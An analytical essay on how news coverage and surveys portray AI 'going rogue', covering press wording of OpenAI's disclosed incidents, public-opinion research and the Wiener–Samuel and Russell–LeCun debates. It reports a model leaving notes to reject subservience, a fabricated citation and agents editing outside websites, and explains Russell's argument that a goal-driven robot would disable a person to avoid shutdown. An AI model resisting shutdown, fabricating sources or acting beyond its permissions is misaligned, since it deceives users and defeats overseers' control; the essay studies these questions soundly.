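News headlines about the same announcement can vary widely in their wording. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, which it called "misalignment". CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* included the full phrase, while ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) used only part of it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) and *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026) used milder terms. *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) used "rogue". These six headlines are a small and unsystematic sample, but they don't suggest that the press as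 a whole portrayed the incidents as a film-style robot rebellion.

The word "rogue" fits some of the incidents much better than others. In one, a model in training left notes on 27 occasions instructing itself not to be subservient to people. In another, a model made up a citation because its instructions required one, which was dishonest but not rebellious.

The rest of Forlini's headline says that one incident involved "removing the 'obligation to be subservient'". In the note that her article quotes, the model told itself to "feel no obligation to be subservient". "Removing" makes this sentence sound like an action, as if a restraint had been in place and was now gone. The note is still worrying, and an OpenAI researcher said that it was cause for investigation, though relatively infrequent. Whether the model would have acted on it is a separate question. The wording alone is weak evidence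 that the model has a will, because language models learn from human writing, which includes many speeches by rebellious robots.

Ordinary verbs can imply that a machine has agency. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that even "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" can presuppose someone who intends to speak. Stronger verbs imply more. If a user tells an agent to keep a file and the agent deletes it, "the agent deleted the file" describes what happened. "The agent refused to keep the file" adds that it understood the instruction and could have followed it. "The agent went rogue" adds that it had escaped its owner's control, and "the agent rebelled" adds that it rejected the owner's right to give orders. Any of these descriptions might be true, but the missing file is evidence only for the first.

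Coverage of an earlier incident shows a similar change. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says that agents "took over" a website, while the first sentence says that they "wrote to outside websites". "Took over" suggests a wish for control, but it isn't an unfair description of the result, since researchers found about 17,000 posts on a wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the headline says that the agents "went rogue", while OpenAI's statement below it says that they used the internet "in unintended ways".

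OpenAI's wording isn't neutral either, since the company has an obvious interest in terms that make its products sound manageable. Its paper *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) attributes unwanted actions to the same persistence that makes its models useful on long tasks, an explanation that is plausible but also flattering. Specialists outside the company use stronger language. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases compiled for a risk report, describes agents that "deliberately acted against their users' intentions" and scores them for overreach and deception. Specialists as well as headline writers therefore use language that attributes intent to AI, and removing all of it could hide a real difference between an agent that makes a mistake and one that conceals it.

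Critics also complain that such language lets companies off lightly. *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* criticises a *Wall Street Journal* alert that said ChatGPT had "admitted to fueling a man's delusions" in a moment of self-reflection. Readers who are told that a chatbot confessed may not ask what its makers did. *Method, Mind, and Morality* cites a related warning from Johnson and Verdicchio that debates about AI risk can mistake the autonomy of machines for that of the people who build and deploy them. The word "rogue" is open to the same objection, because a company that calls an employee rogue is denying responsibility for what he did.

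### Whether wording and films change what people believe

Most critics of anthropomorphic language about AI assume that it affects readers. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 815 people in the United States in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. Most of them read seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got a version with human-like language, which said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other half got a version which said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading.

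For 12 of the 13 measures, including fear of losing control of AI, the data favoured the hypothesis that the two wordings had the same effect. The result for the thirteenth, about whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive. When the researchers looked at language models alone, the result for loss of control was also inconclusive.

Another 97 people read articles that openly warned of catastrophe. Their view of AI's effect on society became much more negative, and they had less confidence in safety testing. The second result is less certain because the questions about testing differed before and after reading. Even these articles produced no clear change in the fear of losing control, but they did lead people to describe a chatbot in more human terms, so human-like language may partly result from alarm rather than cause it.

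An article's content therefore seems to matter more than whether its verbs are human-like, at least after one reading. But Hou and colleagues deliberately used calm articles, and "think" is a much milder word than "rogue". Their experiment also can't rule out a small effect that builds up over years of headlines.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested a phrase closer to the language of rebellion, "killer robots", in an experiment they describe on the politics site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not make people more opposed to them. Asking people first which science fiction films they had seen did not increase opposition across the whole sample either. Carpenter writes elsewhere that people fear killer robots because killer robots are scary, and that the label seems to affect media coverage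 more than public opinion.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. This is a correlation, because Young and Carpenter didn't choose who watched what. Someone who already distrusts military technology may enjoy films in which it goes wrong. Among the most devoted viewers, opposition was even stronger when the questions about films came first. The researchers chose the order of the questions, so this is better evidence that reminding people of films can affect their answers, but only for a small group of enthusiasts.

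Surveys about AI itself have the same weakness. Nader and colleagues (2022) and Brewer and colleagues (2022) both found that viewing science fiction predicts people's attitudes to AI. Films may change attitudes, attitudes may determine which films people choose, or something like age may affect both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign people at random to watch a rebellion film or something else, and then ask whether they thought an intelligent machine would disobey. Fiction has changed attitudes in experiments on subjects other than AI. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence.

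For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None were studying science or technology. Fifty brought up science fiction without prompting. Only eight said it had not influenced them, and seven of those eight had mentioned it. When asked to imagine a very bad future, one student answered "Like the Matrix!" Another said he had never seen *Terminator* but was still influenced by it. The students found good futures harder to describe, and often described little more than better household appliances.

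Most of the students saw some truth in science fiction but thought it greatly exaggerated. Only two thought it highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. They typically put the darkest futures 100 or 200 years away. In the second round of interviews, after many of them had used ChatGPT, they relied less on films and talked more about misinformation and jobs. A few had become more optimistic about AI in reaction to the films.

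Vicsek and Pinter suggest that science fiction may lead people to dismiss a real danger from AI because it sounds like the plot of a film, whereas critics of the genre usually worry that it makes people too afraid. Their interviews make this plausible, since many of the students used the same stories both to imagine a disaster and to place it in the distant future, but the study didn't measure how often people dismiss real dangers for this reason. An experiment could describe the same risk to two groups, mention *Terminator* to only one, and ask both how seriously they took the risk.

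## What the public understands by advanced AI, and how wording changes reported risk

When pollsters ask Americans what AI is, people more often describe a chatbot, a tool or a search engine, and few mention robots or films. But these surveys ask about the AI that people already know, and no published survey seems to ask people to define AGI in their own words. We therefore don't know how many people think, as Deutsch does, that a truly intelligent machine would have a will of its own.

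At least one experiment found that people see more danger in a machine when they are told it is autonomous. But in polls, people worry about harms that obedient machines could cause about as much as they worry about machines escaping control.

### What people say AI is

The Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,119 adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten said chatbots or named a particular one. Only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Another 7% mentioned images and videos, and 3% search engines.

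The answers depend partly on how pollsters ask. In an earlier poll, YouGov asked people to choose from a list of ten technologies, and 20% said they thought first of "robotic automation systems", ahead of text generators (13%) and customer support chatbots (10%). A robotic automation system could be an arm in a car factory, and people who would never have mentioned robots unprompted may choose the phrase from a list. The difference between 20% and 8% is therefore poor evidence that people have stopped associating AI with robots.

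*Welcome to the Brave New World* (2025), a study from the University of Maryland and Texas Tech University, suggests that how people define AI also depends on the setting. It used two national surveys, one about AI at work and one about AI in daily life. Workers wrote mostly about efficiency and automation, while the general public linked AI to a wide range of everyday technologies. People who trusted AI more also defined it in more positive terms, so people's definitions may partly reflect their attitudes towards AI.

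*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 adults by the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research. Asked what an AI does when it answers a question, only 28% chose the right answer, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. The most common answer, chosen by 45%, was that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% said that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said that a human in the background writes each reply. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the right answer.

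Two-thirds of these people chose a database or a script, neither of which leaves a chatbot any room to decide what to do. But the four answers add up to 100%, and none of them was that the AI says what it wants to say, so anyone who believed that had to choose something else.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to asking about obedience. In October 2025 they asked 2,519 adults whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". At least somewhat, 41.5% agreed, while 33.3% disagreed and 25.2% neither agreed nor disagreed. Respondents could disagree without believing that AI has a will, for example because they had seen a chatbot invent a court case without being told to. Of the same respondents, 53.3% said that an AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real.

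About 65% also agreed that generative AI systems should bear responsibility for the consequences of their decisions. The shares who agreed with each statement add up to more than 100%, so at least 6.8% of respondents thought both that these systems only do what people tell them and that the systems should be responsible for the results. Some may have meant that the companies should pay. Others may not have a settled view of whether a chatbot decides anything.

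Surveys that do ask about AGI supply their own definition. For *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, Jones and Skiena (2024) asked nearly 500 American adults in 2021, and a similar number in 2023, about a computer system that could perform any intellectual task a human can. The 2023 respondents agreed more strongly that such a system was possible. Most respondents opposed giving it the same rights as a human being, and opposition was firmer in 2023. Deutsch would give an AGI those rights. Respondents who opposed them may have imagined a machine without a will, or one that had a will but still no claim to such rights.

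People can also have a modest view of current AI and still expect future AI to rebel. Someone who thinks that ChatGPT looks up its answers in a database may conclude that it isn't real AI, and that real AI would be more like HAL. None of these surveys could detect that belief.

### Metaphors for AI

Asking people for a metaphor gives them more freedom than asking them to choose from a list of answers. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, and had them complete the sentence "AI is like ..." and give a reason. They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024, then sorted them into 20 common metaphors, first with software and then by hand.

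The most common metaphors were tools and brains (10% each), followed by search engines (9%), assistants (8%), robots (8%) and computers (7%). Another 4% of answers compared AI to a genie, wizard or fortune teller, 1% to a god and 0.5% to a thief.

No group of metaphors was mainly about rebellion. Metaphors that give a machine a will of its own would most naturally fall into three groups: robots, which included the Terminator; animals (2%); and plants and other living things (2%), which Cheng and colleagues describe as potentially growing beyond human control. One person compared AI to "a tame wolf". But the robots also included one that "has no feelings", and the animals included dogs learning tricks for a reward. Genies in stories are dangerous partly because they do exactly what somebody wishes, so even a frightening metaphor need not involve disobedience.

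Cheng and colleagues also measured how human-like the metaphors were. Their software hides the word "AI" in a sentence and estimates which pronoun would best fill the gap. The score is

log( P(he or she) / P(it) )

where P is the probability that a language model gives to each pronoun. "AI is a teacher" scores above zero, because "he is a teacher" is more likely English than "it is a teacher", and any metaphor above zero counts as human-like. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the study. A separate score for warmth rose by 41%, while one for competence fell by 8%.

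Human-likeness and competence moved in opposite directions over time, and among individual answers they had a very weak negative correlation (−0.07). This suggests that people don't assume a more capable machine must also be more like a person. Most of the metaphors that became more common were friendly, such as teacher, friend and assistant, although "robot" also became more common. People who call AI a teacher presumably expect help from it rather than defiance.

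The question may have discouraged answers about rebellion because it asked how AI works, not what it might do one day. People can also see AI as human-like without thinking it has a will of its own, since human assistants take orders. The study is good evidence of how people picture current AI, but it shows little about what they expect from a much more capable system.

### Polls that describe AI as autonomous

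Because many people have only a vague idea of AI, pollsters often describe it before asking about it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it plainly as "technology that enables computers to complete tasks that humans typically do". An earlier survey, GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, told all respondents that AI can perform tasks or make decisions "without explicit human instructions". Eom and colleagues told respondents that some AI can do what it needs to do "without human supervision".

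Eom and colleagues then described generative AI to the same people as "a tool" that produces new content. On a five-point scale, 48.6% put AI in the top two categories for risk to society, and 40.3% did so for generative AI. The word "tool" may have reassured some of them. But the first description also mentioned self-driving cars, law enforcement and the military, which are frightening for other reasons, and generative AI is a narrower subject, so we can't use the eight-point gap to work out how much of the concern comes from autonomy.

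Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter controls on advanced AI. Respondents first read a description of "Expert-level AI", which began with "autonomous AI systems that can independently pursue complex goals" and added that these systems perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. This is close to Morris and colleagues' definition of AGI, with autonomy added.

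The phrase "independently pursue complex goals" is as ambiguous as "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's charter. The examples in the description, such as running a company's business plan for several years, need only operational autonomy, but a respondent could easily imagine a machine that sets its own goals. The description also mentioned possible benefits and critics' warnings of "significant risks".

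People then rated possible risks as good or bad reasons not to develop the technology. The last column below gives a judgement about each risk that the poll did not ask for.

| Risk of expert-level AI | Good reason not to develop it | Could obedient systems cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways | 64% | Yes, if people give them badly chosen goals |
| Massive concentration of wealth and power | 63% | Yes |
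| AI systems coordinating in ways that exclude humans | 63% | Yes, if their owners allow it |
| Military surveillance and automated weapons | 61% | Yes |
| Mass unemployment | 61% | Yes |
| Systems improving without human permission | 59% | Only if nobody has told them not to |

People appear to fear obedient AI as well as rebellion. The figures for concentrated wealth and power and for unemployment are only one and three points below the figure for harmful goals, respectively. Yet a company gets rich from AI that does what the company wants, and it could hardly replace its staff with machines that refused to work. The item that sounds most like disobedience, systems improving themselves without permission, has the lowest figure of the six.

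The six risk figures are close together, which may be because people who dislike AI agree with any criticism of it. The respondents distinguished more between benefits, which 57% to 83% of them counted as good reasons to develop expert-level AI, with curing diseases at the top. Still, a general dislike of AI could have raised all six risk figures, and the poll can't show which risk respondents would have thought of without a list.

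Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports that Americans who call AI unsafe mainly give three reasons: it produces inaccurate information, bad actors can misuse it, and it isn't subject to enough control and regulation. Rebellion is not prominent when people give their own reasons. Some who mention control may mean that AI could escape it, but the first two reasons don't require AI to want anything.

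The Future of Life Institute's poll also described "Superhuman AI", without the word "autonomous", and got similar results. Between 61% and 66% of respondents saw each of six risks as a good reason not to develop it, including 66% for systems becoming impossible to control and 65% for power concentrated in whoever creates the technology. The poll can't isolate the effect of the word "autonomous", because the same people saw both descriptions and the second differed in other ways. It described a more powerful machine that could "outmaneuver human organizations", and it mentioned warnings of "extreme" rather than "significant" risks. Any of these differences could have offset the effect of leaving the word out. A cleaner test would give half the sample the expert-level description as written and the other half the same text without "autonomous" and "independently".

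Bryson Gillette also found that people who scored higher on a set of 16 questions about what AI can do were more worried about it. Among the highest scorers, 77% counted loss of control over superhuman AI as a good reason not to build it, compared with 52% of the lowest scorers. However, some of the questions were about whether AI can already deceive people or act to prevent its own shutdown, and the poll marked "yes" as correct. People who believe that AI already resists shutdown are likely to worry about losing control of it, so the score partly measures worry as well as knowledge.

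However, the same pattern appears for a risk unrelated to resistance. 72% of the highest scorers and 55% of the lowest objected to expert-level AI because of concentrated wealth and power, almost the same as for harmful goals (72% and 56%).

### Experiments that vary a machine's autonomy

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, tested whether being able to disobey makes machines seem more dangerous. They showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and told others that the robots could only follow commands.

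The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat, both to people's jobs, resources and safety, which psychologists call realistic threats, and to the sense that humans are distinctive, which they call identity threats. It also had more negative attitudes to robots and was more opposed to robotics research. In the statistical analysis, both kinds of threat helped to explain this hostility, and realistic threats were often the more important of the two.

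This is the best evidence that describing disobedience increases perceived risk, but it does not separate disobedience from autonomy. The robots in one version could act autonomously and ignore orders, while those in the other could do neither. Viewers may have reacted to the lack of supervision, the power to refuse, or both. They may also have assumed that the autonomous robots were more capable, and a more capable robot is a greater threat to people's jobs whether or not it obeys.

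It makes sense to worry more about a robot that can ignore the word "stop", because it is harder to control than one that can't, so the result doesn't show that people were being irrational. Saying that a machine can disregard commands gives people new information about it. The label "killer robots", which made no difference in Young and Carpenter's experiment, is only another name for the same weapons.

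Other experiments suggest that autonomy can disturb people even without disobedience. Digital Trends describes one by Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler, in which 92 people wore virtual reality headsets and watched the same scene of two characters making small talk, with neither defying anyone. The researchers told participants different things about whether a human or a computer controlled the characters, and whether the characters followed a script or acted for themselves. Stein and Ohler called the resulting unease with intelligent characters the "uncanny valley of the mind", after the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human.

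In *Stay back, clever thing!* (Liebold, Ohler and Stein, 2019), 125 people interacted with a virtual character that they believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. Participants' sense of control over the situation and their attitudes to human uniqueness both predicted how threatened they felt, and those who felt more threatened disliked the system more. But everyone met a supposedly autonomous character, so the study couldn't compare it with an obedient one. People who are anxious about technology in general might feel both less in control and more threatened.

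*Robocalypse?* (Stapels and Eyssel, 2021) reports mixed evidence that describing a robot as more autonomous makes people more conflicted about it. In the experiment, 163 German students read descriptions of a robot called VIVA that made it more or less autonomous. The researchers expected greater autonomy to strengthen both positive and negative views, and so increase conflict. Students who read about the more autonomous robot did say they felt more conflicted, but they reported no more conflicting thoughts and feelings than the others. The difference in how conflicted they felt was also no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how comfortable each student was with technology. The risks students raised included privacy, data security and social isolation, which a perfectly obedient household robot could cause.

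Stapels and Eyssel measured ambivalence rather than threat, so their result doesn't contradict that of Złotowski and colleagues, but it makes it less likely that autonomy alone reliably turns people against a machine. None of these four studies, nor the experiments on mind attribution, gave people two equally capable, equally autonomous machines that differed only in whether they could refuse an order, so none isolated the effect of disobedience.

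### Why two major polls disagreed

In 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked Americans whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 42% said yes while 41% said no. The same year, Pew found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* tried to explain the difference between the two polls by asking 500 American adults the Ipsos question and having an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking about when they answered.

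Most respondents had been thinking of tools such as ChatGPT, though some mentioned fitness trackers, search engines or medical tools, and some were thinking of AI in abstract or futuristic terms. Their answers differed more according to whether they had considered AI's effects on individuals or on society. Of those who considered only individuals, 62% said that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Of those who considered society, who made up 36% of the sample, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

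Second Raven goes beyond the evidence in concluding that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers. People weren't assigned to think about society or about themselves, and they explained their thinking after answering. Someone who had just said that AI does more harm than good might mention job losses to justify that answer. Also, nearly a third of those who thought about society were still positive overall.

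The replication didn't reproduce the Ipsos result either. Its respondents favoured AI by 50% to 20%, far from an even split. Because Second Raven didn't ask the Pew question, it can't show that a change of perspective would turn the Ipsos answer into the Pew one. The two results may need little explanation anyway, because people can consistently think that AI products are useful and be more worried than excited about AI.

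The interviews make it plausible that "AI" means different things to different respondents, and that this affects their answers. Respondents who thought about society mentioned job losses most often, followed closely by privacy and surveillance. They also worried about misinformation and that large companies would take most of the gains. These concerns are mostly about what companies and governments would do with AI that works as they intend.

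### How worried Americans were in 2026

Americans are worried about AI, but estimates of how many are worried vary widely with the question's wording. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults how concerned they were, and 80% said they were "very" (38%) or "somewhat" (42%) concerned. About ten days later YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to select every word that described how they felt about advances in AI. Only 47% selected "concerned", while 54% selected "cautious". People find it easier to say they are somewhat concerned when asked directly than to select "concerned" from a list that also offers milder words.

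Offering a middle option also affects how much risk people report. Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. In a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, 39% said AI does more harm than good, and 52% said it does equal amounts of each. Quinnipiac didn't report an "equal" category, so some people with mixed feelings probably had to choose a side. The questions also differed in scope, since Quinnipiac asked about daily life and the Bentley-Gallup survey asked about AI's effects in general.

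Within a year, the share of respondents who saw more harm than good in AI rose from 44% to 55% in Quinnipiac's polls and from 31% to 39% in Gallup's. Comparisons within one pollster's series are more reliable than comparisons between pollsters, because the question usually stays the same.

Nearly two-thirds of respondents to Pew's February 2026 survey said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). A Rutgers University survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026 found that half were worried about AI, as were 48% of daily users. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. About a third would let it assist with hiring.

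People who object to an AI making parole decisions unsupervised are objecting to its operational autonomy. They can object without believing that the system wants anything, because a system that follows its instructions perfectly could still treat a prisoner unfairly. Opposition to unsupervised AI is therefore not evidence that the public expects AI to rebel.

These totals don't show which picture of AI people had in mind. One person may be "very concerned" because she expects to lose her job, another because he has seen *The Terminator*, and the poll counts them the same way. Quinnipiac's more detailed questions were mostly about ordinary harms. For example, 70% expected fewer jobs, and most of those who opposed a local data centre gave electricity costs as a reason. A study by Rethink Priorities got closer to people's reasoning by asking them why they reject the risk of extinction.

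Pew asked the same 5,119 people what AI brings to mind and what they expect it to do, so the two sets of answers can be roughly compared. According to The Next Web, 40% said that AI would make society worse, while only 8% thought first of robots or science fiction. Even if all of that 8% were pessimists, at least 32% of the sample, or four out of five pessimists, thought first of something else. But people who think first of something else, such as ChatGPT, may still be most afraid of a hostile AI like Skynet.

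## The argument that a machine without a will cannot be dangerous

Several well-known writers dismiss the fear of an AI takeover because they think machines don't want anything. If they are right, it follows only that a machine won't turn on people out of ambition or malice. Many people who worry about AI fear instead that a machine will cause a disaster while pursuing a goal somebody gave it.

Few members of the public seem to rely on this argument. In a 2023 study of why some Americans didn't see extinction from AI as a global priority, hardly any respondents said that machines have no will or would always stay under control. AI experts may be more open to it, since over a third of those in a small survey expected future AIs to be tools with no goals of their own.

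### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Wiener began his article in *Science* by rejecting the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. Ada Lovelace had written something similar about the Analytical Engine. Wiener wrote that people inferred from this belief that a machine must always stay under its maker's control, and so they "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques".

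His counterexample was a draughts program like the one Samuel had written at IBM. Such a program used records of past games to adjust the weight it gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it could beat its programmer, sometimes with tactics that nobody had foreseen.

Losing at draughts is harmless, so Wiener also imagined a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, because nobody would survive enough of them to train it. It would have to practise on war games, as officers do. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a policy that won a "nominal victory on points" and destroyed the country.

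Wiener compared this to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a magic charm grants a wish for £200. The money arrives as compensation for the death of the owner's son. Wiener concluded that if people can't step in once a machine has started, they need to be sure they have given it the purpose they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

Samuel replied four months later that a machine has no will, only its programmer's intentions. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he adds that a machine "is not a genie" and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He does allow for "subsidiary intentions", which the machine derives from the programmer's intentions by following the programmer's rules.

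The war machine could follow scoring rules its programmers put in, have no will, never malfunction, and still destroy the country. Samuel's reply works better against Wiener's comparison of machines to clever slaves, because a machine without a will can't resent its master. But Wiener's warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose doesn't depend on that comparison, and Samuel's point about wills doesn't answer it.

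Samuel (1962) kept to his view in *Artificial Intelligence*, calling the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) complained that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". But in the same comments he endorsed an earlier paper in which Wiener had said that the danger was not an independent will but "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". That phrase describes the war machine well. Samuel's remaining complaint was that Wiener's followers blamed computers for human failings, but the war machine is equally dangerous whoever is to blame.

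### Pinker, Zador, LeCun and Andreessen

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the modern version of the argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018). He says that people who fear a robot uprising confuse intelligence with motivation, because being smart "is not the same as wanting something". He argues that humans have an urge to dominate rivals because natural selection, a competitive process, produced them, and that engineers could design an intelligent machine without that urge. He compares the fear of an uprising to worrying that jets will swoop down and carry off cattle because they fly better than eagles.

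The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI then at Facebook, made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They wrote that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do", and argued that AI has no survival instinct because it never had to survive natural selection. They also pointed out that male elephants fight for dominance while female Asian elephants cooperate in groups without a clear hierarchy, which suggested to them that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

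Zador and LeCun conclude only that AI is unlikely to take over by accident, not that it is safe. They think people will almost certainly use it as a weapon, and they warn of lost jobs and greater inequality. Their essay ends with the possibility of a third world war between armies of superintelligent robots that "remain under our command".

The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) makes a stronger claim in *Why AI Will Save the World*, calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He writes that AI has no wants or goals because it isn't alive, and that it won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". Fortune (2023) reports his view that AI is just a "technical development" that responds to prompts. He treats people's misuse of AI as a separate risk. To show that the present alarm about AI isn't the first, he links to an article by Pessimists Archive,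 a project that documents old panics about technology. The article presents Wiener as the original AI doomer and describes Samuel's objections.

These writers are right that intelligence is different from an urge to dominate. Many people who fear AI agree, because they accept the orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence as separate from goals. If a very intelligent machine can have almost any goal, it might not want power, but it might also place no value on human life.

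The argument fails because something with no urge to harm people can still harm them on a large scale, as a flood does when it drowns a town. Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals is also doubtful in the sense that matters here. In an essay for a book inspired by Wiener, Pinker credits him with explaining purposes and goals in terms of feedback and control. A thermostat has a goal in this sense, because it compares the temperature with a target and acts to close the gap. An AI that keeps rewriting a program until it passes a test also has a goal, whether or not it wants anything.

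Pinker has a separate answer to Wiener's worry about badly chosen goals. He considers an AI that floods a town to maintain the water level behind a dam. He thinks such stories are self-refuting because they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and an AI that can rewire human brains but misunderstands a simple request. In his view, working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence.

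This argument is better than the one about motivation because it gives a reason to think the machine would pursue the right goal. But a machine might understand what people meant and still act on what they wrote down, much as a tax lawyer can understand a law's purpose while helping a client get around it. Testing also has limits, since only a nuclear war would show for certain how Wiener's machine would behave in one.

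### Why a robot that fetches coffee might resist being switched off

Zador and LeCun assume that a machine would protect itself only if it had a survival instinct. The theory of instrumental convergence implies that almost any task could lead it to do so. In an online discussion of their article, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated this point with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee.

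Suppose the robot scores 1 point for delivering the coffee and nothing else affects its score. There is a 1% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables this person. Its expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button first. A robot that maximises its expected score will therefore press the button.

The robot would do the same if the chance of being switched off were one in a million. Russell stresses that it has "no hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct. It resists control because it has to stay switched on to carry out its order. Staying on is one of Samuel's "subsidiary intentions", derived from the programmer's intention that somebody should get coffee.

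This is also why Russell (2016), in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, criticised people who say we can just switch machines off, "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility".

The example leaves out two things that would matter in practice. Attacking a person might fail, and the robot's designers could penalise it. Let *p* be the chance that the person switches the robot off. Let *r* be the chance that the robot fails even after pressing the button, for example because other people come and stop it. Let *d* be the number of points that the designers take away for disabling someone. The robot then presses the button only if

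(1 − *r*) − *d* > 1 − *p*

which simplifies to *p* > *r* + *d*. Most of the replies to Russell amount to claims about one of these three numbers.

### LeCun's and Zador's replies

LeCun said that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to protect itself, so people can turn it off. That is true if its task is to deliver one cup. But the task of keeping an office supplied with coffee never ends, and neither does a program's task of maximising a company's profits.

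He also said that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and rather incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding more later. He compared this to building cars without brakes. In the formula, he expects designers to set *d* high enough. If *p* is 0.01, a penalty of 0.02 is enough, because pressing the button then gives an expected score of at most 0.98, while leaving the person alone gives 0.99.

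A penalty only covers what the designers thought of. Zador remarked that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He meant that killing people is an unlikely solution, but Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. A penalty for disabling people wouldn't apply to the force field, so the robot could again have an expected score of 1. If the designers penalised force fields as well, the robot would have a reason to find something else they hadn't listed.

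LeCun's other points are about *r*. He said that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that people could build a second machine solely to defeat it. Zador added that people would retaliate, and he compared the killer robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and chooses 642 and −638, a valid but unnatural solution.

These are good reasons to expect a weak robot to leave people alone, but they are less reassuring about a machine powerful enough to expect to win. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, who acted as a kind of moderator, suggested that the defensive machines might make things worse, because they would have weapons and could also have the wrong goals.

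LeCun cited Facebook as evidence that people can correct a bad objective, since the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that Facebook had given the wrong objective to a very powerful system in the first place. Both descriptions are accurate, and the mistake was easier to fix because Facebook's software did nothing to prevent the change.

By this stage the debate had moved well beyond survival instincts. Bengio summed it up as a question of whether people can give machines the right values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not, because failure could mean extinction.

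### Philosophical objections to instrumental convergence

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that something can be useful for many goals but denies that agents with those goals will therefore pursue it. He writes that money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that machines will pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowers humanity. Thorstad argues that neither the leading informal arguments nor the best-known mathematical theorems about power-seeking show this.

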